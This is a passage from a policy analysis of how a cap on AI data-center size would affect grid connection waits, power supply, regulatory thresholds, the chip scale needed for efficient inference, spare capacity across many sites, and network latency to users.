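| Under 5 MW | 12 months | 18 months |
| 5–20 MW | 18 months | 32 months |
| 100–200 MW | About 30 months | 49 months |
| Above 200 MW | About 30 months | 56 months |

Study time increases most at 20 MW, where federal rules move a plant from the small-generator procedure to the large-generator one. Above 20 MW, size barely affects the time it takes to reach an agreement. If data centers followed the same pattern, a 10 MW cap would cut the wait by about two years compared with a site above 200 MW, and a 100 MW cap would cut it by seven months.

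Data centers may not follow the same pattern as power plants, because a new plant adds supply while a data center needs others to have supply available. Rand and colleagues also count only plants on the transmission grid, so their figure of 32 months may be too long for a data center on a local circuit. Thomas and Matevosyan say local connections tend to be quicker because they face shorter queues, simpler studies and fewer permits, and are less likely to need a new substation. Thomas and Matevosyan don't give waiting times by size.

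No comparable record for data centers appears to exist. *Large Load Reform*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis by Majkut, Garcia, Gilchrist and colleagues, reports that developers in some American regions wait as long as seven years to connect large loads in general. Region can affect waiting times as much as size does. Rand and colleagues find that power plants in Texas get through the grid connection process faster than those in most other organized markets.

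Texas also has the clearest figures on demand for connections. By March 2026, developers there had filed 551 requests for large loads, mostly data centers, totaling more than 410 GW, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85.5 GW. Many of these projects will never open, and some requests are duplicates, because developers who can't predict the wait sometimes file several applications for one facility. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, designed its process when it had 40 to 50 large loads.

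The average Texas request is for about 740 MW. If a 100 MW cap forced developers to divide the same 410 GW into sites drawing 114 MW each, ERCOT would have about 3,600 requests to study instead of 551. Speculative projects might drop out, but ERCOT's engineers would still face far more work. The new "batch" method should help because it lets them study nearby projects together. Ten sites in one area could share a study, but they would also share any delay that results from it.

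### Spare capacity on the existing grid

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Norris and colleagues, who found that the American grid could supply 76 GW of new data centers if those data centers reduced their power use for about 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time. Even if a site shut down completely for those hours, the idle capacity would cost its owner only about $21,000 per megawatt a year, based on a yearly cost of $8.5 million per megawatt of AI capacity. Lost sales would add to that unless the provider could send requests elsewhere.

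The 76 GW is a national total, but a developer needs capacity at a particular place. The 23 gas plants in Epoch AI's plan for a 10 GW training run each have 300 to 800 MW to spare. The plant with the most, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates 2 percent of its potential annual output because it runs mainly at peak times. None of the 23 could supply a gigawatt campus, but each could supply between two and six 100 MW sites, or at least 26 sites of 10 MW.

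Epoch AI doubts that these specific plants would be available, but the example shows that small sites can use spare capacity sooner because they fit into gaps too small for a campus. Some utilities now publish maps of where their local networks can take more demand, which helps developers find such gaps before they apply. Utilities may also prefer smaller customers. If an AI company goes bankrupt, the utility can more easily find a new buyer for 100 MW than for a gigawatt, and it will have spent less on equipment to serve the smaller site.

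Promising to cut demand at peak times can speed up a grid connection for a site of any size, which reduces the advantage of small sites. Majkut and colleagues describe services that let flexible customers connect earlier or more cheaply, although only a few grid operators offer them. These services suit an inference provider with sites in several regions because it can redirect requests when one region is short of power. A hundred small sites in the same region would all have to cut back at once.

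### Generating power on site

Some developers avoid the wait by building their own power plants. Majkut and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 40 GW of data centers will use on-site power. Another firm, Halcyon, has identified 28 GW of gas plants in development for this purpose.

Gas plants have economies of scale. In a combined-cycle plant, a gas turbine drives one generator, and its hot exhaust makes steam that drives another. The best large ones turn about 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. Small turbines without the steam stage typically convert 35 to 40 percent, and piston engines 40 to 45 percent. Large plants also tend to cost less per kilowatt, because the turbine hall, controls and crew don't grow in proportion to output.

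With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, fuel for one megawatt of IT capacity would cost about $160,000 a year at 60 percent efficiency and $240,000 at 40 percent. If the smaller equipment, including spare units, also costs $1,000 per kilowatt more to buy, that adds about $150,000 a year at Epoch AI's recovery factor of 0.13. Together with the $80,000 difference in fuel, the extra cost is $230,000 a year, a little under 3 percent of the yearly cost of AI capacity and about as much as the extra construction cost of a 10 MW site. A site that uses its own generators only until the grid connection arrives would pay the extra fuel cost for just a few years. Developers rushing to open large campuses often install rows of small turbines and engines too, so large sites don't always get the benefit of scale.

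A 10 MW cap would effectively rule out a dedicated combined-cycle plant, leaving engines, small turbines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. A 100 MW site could support a small combined-cycle plant, though it would be less efficient than the largest ones. Neither site could use the whole output of a conventional nuclear reactor, which is typically around a gigawatt. Interconnection.fyi, a newsletter on grid connections, reports that Amazon and the owner of the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas want to build up to 1,200 MW of data centers at the 2,400 MW plant. Under a 100 MW cap, Amazon would need twelve sites to use that much power. Companies are developing smaller reactors, but these lose some of the savings from size because each one still needs a license, guards, and trained operators.

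Small sites are easier to supply with gas. Epoch AI points out that a gigawatt of on-site generation needs major infrastructure, such as a large pipeline, while a 10 MW site can often use an existing local main.

A facility cap limits computing equipment, so several data centers could legally share a large off-site power plant. A 500 MW plant could supply four 100 MW sites. If the plant sent them electricity through private lines, the sites would have to be close together, and state laws often restrict who may sell power to several customers. Regulators might also treat data centers with a common power supply as one campus. If the power went over the public grid instead, each data center would need a grid connection, and so would the plant, for which the median wait at that size is 56 months. A shared plant can match the fuel costs of a large on-site plant, but the developer loses the speed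 that made on-site power attractive.

One rule favors small sites that generate their own electricity. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, has allowed customers to subtract on-site generation from the demand on which they pay transmission charges. The National Law Review reports that federal regulators accepted a 50 MW threshold for this practice, which had no limit before. A 100 MW site that ran entirely on its own power would exceed the threshold, while a 10 MW site would stay under it.

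### Rules that depend on size

Texas has the most formal rules for large loads. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires developers to pay a study fee of at least $100,000, prove they control the land, and make large financial commitments for new transmission equipment. It also lets ERCOT require equipment that can disconnect a site remotely in an emergency. ERCOT's full study applies to sites with a peak demand of 75 MW or more, and separate loads on one site count together. Thomas and Matevosyan describe different thresholds in other regions, including the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States.

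| Rule | Threshold | Would it cover a 10 MW site drawing 11.4 MW? | Would it cover a 100 MW site drawing 114 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas large-load study | 75 MW | No | Yes |
| SPP large-load process | 10 MW at 69 kilovolts or less; 50 MW at higher voltages | Yes, on a local line | Yes |
| New York system study | 80 MW below 115 kilovolts; 10 MW at 115 or above | Only at 115 kilovolts or above | Yes |
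| El Paso Electric process | Above 20 MW | No | Yes |
| Federal proposal of October 2025 | Above 20 MW | No | Yes |

A site built to a 100 MW cap would exceed all of these thresholds. Its developer would go through the same procedures as the developer of a gigawatt campus, though with less equipment to study. The developer could avoid the Texas study only by limiting the site to about 65 MW of IT capacity. A 10 MW site would avoid most of the rules, but in SPP it would have to shrink to under 9 MW to do so. Shrinking might be a mistake, since SPP's process includes a 90-day study for large loads that come with their own generation.

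Thomas and Matevosyan report that some developers in New York split their projects into several sites of about 35 MW to stay below an 80 MW threshold. This is the best available evidence that companies will accept smaller sites in exchange for an easier connection. That advantage could disappear, because New York's grid operator is reconsidering its thresholds. Thomas and Matevosyan suggest that regional operators collect all requests above a set size, such as 20 to 25 MW, but warn operators to choose a size that doesn't encourage splitting.

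National rules are not yet settled. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider reforms for loads above 20 MW. FERC asked whether studies for flexible loads could take as little as 60 days, and whether large loads should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. In June 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to show that their rules met five criteria, including faster studies and protection for other customers' bills. Majkut and colleagues judged that existing policies plausibly met only 6 of the 30 combinations of operator and criterion.

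Those orders apply only to the six regional operators, which leaves out Texas and much of the South and West, according to the law firm Linklaters. Five of the operators have since submitted reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). Under its plan, PJM would study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If PJM can keep to one year for projects of every size, small sites will lose much of their advantage there.

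PJM's earlier attempts at reform went slowly. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reported in June that none of PJM's new transmission services for data centers beside power plants was final. POWER, a trade magazine, expected the full system to start in 2027. In October, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan to cut off large loads during shortages if they had not brought matching new generation. According to Howland (2026), FERC found that the plan intruded on state powers and appeared discriminatory.

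Congress is also working on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades. The bill won a vote by 417 to 3 in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). By late November the Senate had passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which could change how data centers negotiate with utilities and use on-site power, according to Vincent (2026, *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*).

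Regulatory staff in Virginia have proposed that the customer who triggers certain new transmission equipment should pay for it up front, Interconnection.fyi reports. Such a rule could help or hurt small sites. A 10 MW site that fits on an existing circuit needs little or no new equipment. But once several small sites have used up a circuit's capacity, the next one could have to pay for an entire substation, with only 10 MW of computing to cover the cost.

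### The value of a year

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a loss of $543 million, or $5.4 million per megawatt, if a 100 MW site opens a year late. Building at 10 MW costs $1.4 million more per megawatt than building above 20 MW, so a small site would make up the difference by opening just over three months sooner. Delay costs even more if the building is finished and the chips have arrived. At the capital costs given earlier, idle servers and buildings cost their owner about $9 million per megawatt each year.

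Small sites also have higher running costs. The table shows the total extra cost over ten years, undiscounted, divided by the value of a year.

| | 10 MW cap | 100 MW cap |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per MW per year | $290,000 to $720,000 | Under $60,000 |
| Extra cost per MW over ten years | $2.9 million to $7.2 million | Under $0.6 million |
| Earlier opening needed to make up for it | 6 to 16 months | Under 6 weeks |

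If data centers got power two years sooner, as the power plant record suggests, a 10 MW site would be worth more to its owner than a share of a campus, even with the highest extra costs. Saving seven months at 100 MW would be worth about $3.2 million per megawatt, over five times the extra cost. On these numbers, companies should already be choosing smaller sites wherever the grid is slow, and in New York some are. Elsewhere, many developers still prefer large campuses. They may get power faster than the averages suggest, value having their chips together for training, or find a hundred applications harder to manage than one.

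A cap would shorten the wait for power where local lines are the bottleneck and the sites are far enough apart to use different lines. An inference provider building ten sites would benefit most, because it can start serving customers from the first site while the other nine wait for power. A company that needs all ten sites for one training run has to wait for the last one to be connected.

If a region is short of power plants, dividing a gigawatt into small sites doesn't help, because they need at least as much electricity in total. Filing ten applications instead of one would lengthen the wait if the utility studied them one at a time, if they all depended on the same new line, or if the utility had too few engineers. A cap would make each of these more likely, because every developer would seek small connections at once. A 10 MW site connects quickly today partly because most of the big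 AI projects are in a different queue. Under a 10 MW cap, replacing a gigawatt campus would take a hundred applications, many of them to local utilities that rarely handle 10 MW loads.

A 1 GW cap would avoid most of this. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, has said that some sites could readily support a gigawatt, but 5 GW would "take some work". Epoch AI notes that even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. A company that had to build five gigawatt campuses would file five applications instead of one, but each campus would be more likely to find a grid connection that could supply it.

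## How many linked chips efficient inference needs

A facility cap could also reduce the amount of inference per megawatt if a model needed more closely linked chips to run efficiently than one site can hold. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that about ten chips can hold one of the best models and that efficiency improves in larger groups of "perhaps around 128 chips". The 10,000 H100s in a 10 MW site would make 78 groups of that size. If efficient inference instead required tens of thousands of linked chips, a 10 MW site would be too small, and the loss could far exceed the extra cost of buildings and power.

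That estimate is rough. Scher and Thiergart base their calculations on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, and say that little public data existed on large inference clusters. The figure of 128 in their worked example comes from the groups of chips Meta used to train Llama, not from a measurement of inference. Engineers have since published much better data.

### How a model answers a request

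A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, or weights, sit in memory attached to the chips. In the first phase of a request, prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. In the second phase, decode, they generate the answer one token at a time. For each token they must read the weights from memory again, which takes far longer than the arithmetic.

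The chips also keep intermediate results for every earlier token so they don't have to reprocess the conversation at each step. Engineers call this store the KV cache. *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026), from LMSYS, a group that develops open-source serving software, gives its size as 35,136 bytes per token for a DeepSeek model. At that size, a conversation of 136,000 tokens takes up about 4.8 GB.

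Reading all the weights to produce one token for one user is wasteful, so providers process many users' requests together in a batch. Each reading of the weights then produces a token for everyone in the batch. If W is the size of the weights, n the number of users, m the size of each user's cache and R the speed at which the chip reads memory, the chip time spent on each token is roughly:

time per token = W / (n × R) + m / R

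Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored at half a byte each, or 35 GB. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB a second. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, put its cost at about $2.60 an hour. If each conversation takes up 0.25 GB, the formula gives these results:

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | $7.60 |
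| 10 | 89 | $0.81 |
| 100 | 56 | $0.13 |

Real chips fall short of these speeds, but the same pattern holds. The time per user spent reading the weights falls as more users share each read, but the time spent reading the cache doesn't, because each user has a separate one. Memory also limits the batch, to 180 users in this example. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100's arithmetic units are fully busy at about 148 users, after which a bigger batch takes proportionally longer and no longer reduces the time per user.

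Large batches slow down each user's answer. In one configuration from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. A provider that sells fast answers pays more per token, whatever the size of its site.

### Splitting a model across chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, or even on one server. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. That is nearly all the memory of a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that the model needs more than one such server.

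Engineers can split every layer of a model across several chips, which then exchange partial results after each layer. Mixture-of-experts models can be split more efficiently. Each layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek's R1, a model from 2025, has 256 experts per layer and selects eight for each token, so each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

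Routing each token to only a few experts saves arithmetic but makes batching less effective, because each expert processes only one token in 32. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 running R1 needs about 4,700 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy, instead of the 148 it would need if every expert processed every token. An eight-chip server can hold the caches of only about 2,200 users with 32,000 tokens each.

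The usual solution is expert parallelism, which spreads the experts over a larger group of chips. Going from eight chips to 64 reduces the number of R1's experts on each chip from 32 to four. Each chip then has fewer weights to read, and its experts receive tokens from every user the group serves. But the chips must send each token to the right experts and collect the results at every layer. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) finds that this takes much less communication than splitting every layer across the chips, because the volume of data stops growing once the group is much larger than the number of experts each token uses.

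*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) shows that the benefit of linking more chips depends on batch size. It tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 8 to 64 chips in one rack, keeping the number of tokens per chip constant. At 128 tokens per chip, going from eight chips to 64 reduced the number of experts on each chip from 48 to six and cut the time for an expert layer from 182 to 103 microseconds. At one token per chip, the larger group didn't reduce the work, because each chip still had to read several experts' weights for a handful of tokens. Very large batches didn't benefit either, because each chip had the same amount of arithmetic to do regardless of group size.

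Large providers also use separate sets of chips to process prompts (prefill) and generate answers (decode), because processing a long prompt can delay other users' answers. The prefill chips send the finished cache to the decode chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes this arrangement in DeepSeek's own service. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek used 32 chips for prefill and 144 for decode, and each decode chip averaged 1,850 tokens a second. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links.

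The 144-chip group is the best support for Scher and Thiergart's estimate, but it would use only a small fraction of the power of a 10 MW site. DeepSeek reported that its entire service for V3 and R1 peaked at 278 servers on one day in February 2025. Those servers hold 2,224 chips and draw a little over 2 MW.

### Small groups against large ones

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (May 2025) described an open reproduction of DeepSeek's system on 96 H100s. It generated 22,300 tokens a second per eight-chip server, or about 2,790 per chip. Yuan and Long compare this with a single server that gave 16 users 17 tokens a second each. They calculate that a million tokens cost $21 on the single server, about 80 times the $0.26 they cost on the cluster.

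That gap is much too big to apply to a facility cap. The calculation counts all 96 chips as generating tokens, although the system reserved some for prompts, and it compares the cluster with a nearly empty server. Yuan and Long are also arguing for a rival chip aimed at customers too small to fill a cluster.

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* is a fairer test. It ran the same model in May 2026 on two systems with chips of the same generation. Fast links join all 72 chips in the GB200 rack, but only the eight chips within each server in the B200 system. Both systems used several servers or trays and separated prefill from decode, so the main difference was that the experts could spread over up to 32 chips in the GB200 rack but at most eight in the B200 system.

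| Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens, eight-chip servers | Cost per million tokens, 72-chip rack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.044 | $0.044 |
| 60 | $0.059 | $0.056 |
| 100 | $0.178 | $0.091 |
| 125 | $0.576 | $0.149 |
| 200 | $1.63 | $1.42 |
| 250 | $2.81 | $3.30 |

The rack has a big advantage only at intermediate speeds, but SemiAnalysis places most chat and reasoning services in that range. At low speeds, batches are so large that eight chips are efficient enough. At very high speeds, there are too few users for spreading the experts across more chips to help, and the rack's higher price makes it the worse choice.

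The advantage comes from the rack's links, which let each chip send 900 GB a second to the others, while a chip in a B200 server can send only 50 GB a second to another server. For a 61-layer model on the slower links, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates that exchanging tokens would take 242 microseconds per layer. Each step would then take at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits a user to about 68 tokens a second. Producing several tokens per step can raise that limit, but the rack's links are 18 times as fast and barely slow the model down.

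Nvidia reports that in its own test on GB200 racks, spreading the experts over 32 chips instead of eight produced up to 1.8 times as many tokens per chip, at 100 tokens a second for each user. Nvidia sells the racks, so this is probably close to the best case.

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* found that a rack produced 3.1 times as much output per chip as B200 servers. This comparison overstates the value of linking chips, because only the rack separated prefill from decode. The measurements within the rack are more useful. Decode groups of eight and 16 chips peaked at almost the same rate, about 12,580 tokens a second per chip, although the larger group answered each user faster.

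Linking several racks doesn't appear to increase output per chip. StorageReview reports that four linked GB300 racks with 288 chips ran DeepSeek-R1 at 1,555,110 tokens a second, or 5,400 per chip, in the test that imitates live traffic in version 6.0 of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. *NVIDIA Sets New MLPerf Inference Records* reports 8,064 per chip for a single GB300 rack. In the test without time limits, the four racks produced 8,660 per chip and the single rack produced 9,821. The four-rack setup may have had less tuning, but a company that owned all 288 chips would do better to run four separate copies of the model, one on each rack.

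Slow links can make a large group of chips less efficient than a small one. *PALS* (2026) found that several mixture-of-experts models all produced fewer tokens per joule when their experts were spread over more servers. For a model with only 8 billion parameters, *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) found that tokens per dollar peaked at two GPUs. At eight, communication took up half of each decode step. With a cheaper type of chip that had many fast links, tokens per dollar kept rising as the group grew.

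### Newer models, long conversations and agents

Coding agents have changed the workload since DeepSeek published its figures. An agent may call a model hundreds of times in one session, and each call includes everything earlier in the session. Quilici and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro by replaying real coding sessions. The median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and one request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens.

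Larger groups of chips serve long conversations more efficiently, but the gain shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a group running DeepSeek R1 uses 216 GB on each 288 GB chip for weights and caches. Yuan and Long put the weights at roughly 400 GB, so in a group of eight they would take up 50 GB of each chip, leaving it room for 34 conversations of 136,000 tokens. Each chip would have room for 39 in a group of 16, 42 in a group of 32, and 43 in a group of 64. Once the weights take up little of each chip, adding chips raises the number of users and the cost in about the same proportion.

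Engineers now run agents on smaller systems than the one DeepSeek used in 2025. *ISER-MoE* (2026) reports serving DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 40 to 56 chips of a GB300 rack. The largest setup had five prefill groups of eight chips and one decode group of 16, and it handled 2,626 requests at once. Setups that answered faster used decode groups of 32.

Whether agents need the rack depends on the model. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* compares systems at 50 tokens a second for each user. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 54 percent more on a GB300 rack than on B200 servers. Kimi K3 cost 63 percent less on the GB300 rack but 9 percent more on the older GB200 rack, so fast links alone can't explain the saving. For MiniMax M3, a model with about 430 billion parameters, Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary servers cost less than the racks and that the best setup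 split the model over two chips.

Other tests favor the rack more strongly. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) counts the coding agents a system can serve at once per megawatt its chips draw. Daniel Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the slowest speed target, a GB300 rack served 61,354 agents per megawatt and a single B300 server served 21,053. Those results date from June 2026, and software has improved quickly since. A later edition of SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost the same to run on B300 servers and the GB300 rack at 100 tokens a second, after both costs had fallen by 56 percent within weeks. B200 servers couldn't run the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro at that speed.

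All these systems would fit easily in a 10 MW site. The table uses assumed power draws of 1 kilowatt per H100 or H800 and 2 kilowatts per newer chip.

| Serving system | Chips in one complete system | Systems in a 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart's estimate | 128 H100s | 78 |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | 176 H800s | 56 |
| LMSYS, 2025 | 96 H100s | 104 |
| *ISER-MoE*, 2026 | 40 to 56 GB300s | 89 to 125 |
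| One full rack | 72 GB300s | About 70 |

Scher and Thiergart's figure of 128 chips therefore looks like a generous upper estimate for most current models, and their figure of ten is enough for some. The minimum efficient scale of inference is about one rack, or 0.14 MW. Developers of closed models don't publish their models' sizes, so those models could need more. Quilici and colleagues treat Kimi K3 as similar in size to Anthropic's largest models. A model ten times as big as Kimi K3 would have 14 terabytes of weights, which would fill 49 GB300 chips, and conversations would need additional memory. Even if it needed five racks to run well, a 10 MW site could hold 14 copies.

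With or without a facility cap, small providers have a different problem: finding enough users to fill even one large group. Yuan and Long put the price of such a cluster at $4 million to $13 million and note that it needs thousands of simultaneous users to pay off.

### Spare capacity at many small sites

Dividing a fleet among a hundred sites could still waste chips, because demand at each site rises and falls separately. If customers arrive independently and average demand is D, actual demand typically differs from the average by about √D. To run short no more than about 0.2 percent of the time, a provider needs roughly:

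capacity = D + 3√D

Suppose each customer rents a whole rack by the hour. A 10 MW site with average demand for 49 racks needs 49 + 3 × √49 = 70 racks, which is all it can hold. A hundred such sites need 7,000 racks, while a single campus with the same total demand of 4,900 racks needs 4,900 + 3 × √4,900 = 5,110.

| Arrangement | Racks needed | Spare capacity above average demand |
|---|---|---|
| One campus | 5,110 | 4% |
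| Ten larger sites, or 100 small ones that share demand in groups of ten | 5,560 | 14% |
| 100 small sites that share nothing | 7,000 | 43% |

A hundred isolated sites need 37 percent more racks than the campus. At $8.5 million per megawatt per year, the extra racks would cost over $3 million a year for each megawatt the campus needs, more than four times the highest estimate for construction, staff, cooling and fiber combined. Sharing demand within groups of ten sites removes about three-quarters of the excess, and sharing among all hundred removes nearly all of it. Ten sites under a 100 MW cap would need 9 percent more racks than the campus if they shared no demand.

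The loss is far smaller when users share chips, as they do at most inference providers. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip on a GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a 10 MW site with 5,000 chips could serve about 290,000 agents at once. Under the formula, a site with average demand of 250,000 agents needs spare capacity for another 1,500, or 0.6 percent. A campus with a hundred times the demand needs 0.06 percent. The extra spare capacity at small sites costs about $45,000 per megawatt a year, even if those sites never share requests.

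Real demand is less regular than the formula assumes. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes how agents launch helpers in bursts, with each helper starting from a new prompt. If requests came in groups of ten, the reserve at a 10 MW site would rise to 1.9 percent. Daily peaks require a much larger reserve. In its busiest period in February 2025, DeepSeek used 23 percent more servers than its average. But a single campus needs that extra capacity too if every site is busy at the same hour.

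A provider spreads demand across its sites with a router that sends each new session to a site with room, though this adds some delay for users. Moving a session that has already started is harder because its cache is on particular chips. Quilici and colleagues saw this problem within a single group of four chips that kept separate caches. Sessions often returned to a chip that did not hold their cache, and the system reused only 28.8 percent of the earlier tokens when 96 percent was theoretically possible.

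A session can still move when a site is full. Sending a 4.8 GB cache over a 10-gigabit connection takes about four seconds. Reprocessing the 136,000 tokens at the new site instead would take an eight-chip H100 server at least 2.6 seconds at the prefill speed LMSYS measured on short prompts. Either delay is tolerable for a small share of sessions. The router can avoid most moves by leaving a little room at each site for existing sessions to grow and sending new sessions elsewhere.

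Spreading capacity across more sites also reduces the backup needed in case one fails. A provider with a hundred equal sites can cover the loss of one with about 1 percent more capacity. A provider with ten needs 11 percent more, and a provider with two would have to double its capacity.

Neoclouds that lease whole racks can also limit the waste by placing each new customer at any site with free racks. This doesn't work when a customer wants a hundred racks side by side, because no 10 MW site can hold that many.

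## How much distance to users matters for inference

A provider with many small sites will sometimes send a request to a more distant one because the nearest site's chips are busy. This adds some delay. Whether the user notices depends on how long the model takes to answer, which for most leading models is now seconds or minutes.

### Where the time goes

Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh (2026), in *GORGO*, divide the time to first token, the delay between a user's request and the first piece of the model's answer, into three parts:

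time to first token = network + queue + prefill

The network delay is the round trip between the user and the site. The queueing delay is the wait while the chips work on other people's requests. Prefill takes longer for long prompts, unless the site still holds most of the conversation in its cache.

Generation comes next, and its duration is the number of tokens divided by the model's speed. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before the user sees any of the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore defines a separate measure, the time to first answer token, which includes reasoning time.

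Published latency figures are measured from different starting points. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) measures from when the serving system accepts the request, which leaves out the time the request takes to get there. Artificial Analysis measures from when the user's computer sends the request. It runs every test from one Google cloud region in Iowa, so its results may favor providers with chips nearby.

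Distance normally adds the same delay to every token, so an answer from a site 3,000 km away starts later than one from a nearby site but streams at the same pace.

### What a kilometer costs

Light travels through fiber at about 204,000 km a second, according to *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026). That is 4.9 microseconds per kilometer each way. Real cables follow railways, highways and pipelines, and routers add delays. To account for this, *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule of thumb of multiplying the straight-line distance by 2.1 before dividing by the speed of light in fiber.

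| Round trip | Site 100 km away | Site 3,000 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly straight fiber | 1 ms | 29 ms |
| Typical internet route | 2 ms | 62 ms |

The more distant site therefore adds about 60 milliseconds (ms). Microsoft reports similar delays on its private network, with median round trips of 56 to 61 ms in June 2025 between its two cloud regions in Virginia and its region in Arizona, roughly 3,000 km away.

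A device with no open connection to the site typically needs two more round trips to set up a secure one, which would bring the extra delay to about 180 ms. Cloud companies can avoid most of this by placing a small relay, which needs no AI chips, near the user. *Measuring Latency Reduction and the Digital Divide of Cloud Edge Datacenters* (Martin and Dogar, 2023) describes an Amazon service in which the user connects to such a relay, which passes the traffic to the distant data center over Amazon's own network.

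### How long the models take

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra takes 3.07 seconds to produce its first answer token on the lowest effort setting, 5.91 on medium and 200 on the highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The median for models in a similar price range is 12.58 seconds. Artificial Analysis reports 2.27 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1 on its lowest setting. It measured GPT-6 Astra's output speed at 54 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer takes another nine seconds.

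With reasoning turned off, prompt length has the largest effect on the time to first token. Epoch AI measured this time for prompts of different lengths, using a connection that stayed open. GPT-6 Sol took 1.32 seconds with 50,000 tokens and 17.43 seconds with 850,000. For Claude Sonnet 5, every additional 10,000 tokens added 129 ms. Moving the site 3,000 km away would therefore delay Sonnet 5's answer about as much as adding 4,700 tokens, or a few pages, to the prompt.

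Small models start answering much sooner. The fastest in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* are Tiny Aya Global, which takes 0.18 seconds to produce its first answer token, and Phi-4 Multimodal, which takes 0.40 seconds.

### Which uses would notice

The table adds 60 ms to the delays above. Its last row assumes a model as fast as Tiny Aya Global that writes 20 tokens at 200 tokens per second.

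| Use | Delay before adding distance | Share of the new total due to 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Hard reasoning (GPT-6 Astra, highest effort) | 200 seconds | 0.03% |
| Chat with a little reasoning (GPT-6 Astra, lowest effort) | 3.07 seconds | 2% |
| Question about a 50,000-token document (GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning) | 1.32 seconds | 4% |
| Live speech (Phi-4 Multimodal) | 0.40 seconds | 13% |
| Code completion (very small model) | 0.28 seconds | 18% |

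Agents call a model many times, so network delays add up, but so does the time spent on the rest of the task. GPT-6 Astra on its highest setting averages 19.2 minutes per task in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. If an agent made 200 calls in that time and each one crossed 3,000 km, the network trips would add 12 seconds, or 1 percent.

Chat users can start reading at the first token, and *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) puts typical reading speed at 6 tokens a second, far slower than GPT-6 Astra writes. A person who has already waited three seconds for a chatbot is unlikely to leave over another 60 ms. Small delays matter more in online shops, where customers load one page after another and each should appear almost at once. In an often-quoted experiment, Amazon lost 1 percent of sales for every 100 ms of delay, which would make 60 ms worth 0.6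 percent of revenue.

For code completion, the delay that matters is the time to the last token, because half a line of code isn't much use. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) tested several commercial services in July 2025 and found that total delay tended to rise as output increased from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Completions are short and come from fast models, so distance is a noticeable part of the wait. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) found that even small network delays can cancel out a server's speed advantage over a chip in the user's own device, though the server remained the better choice where accuracy mattered more.

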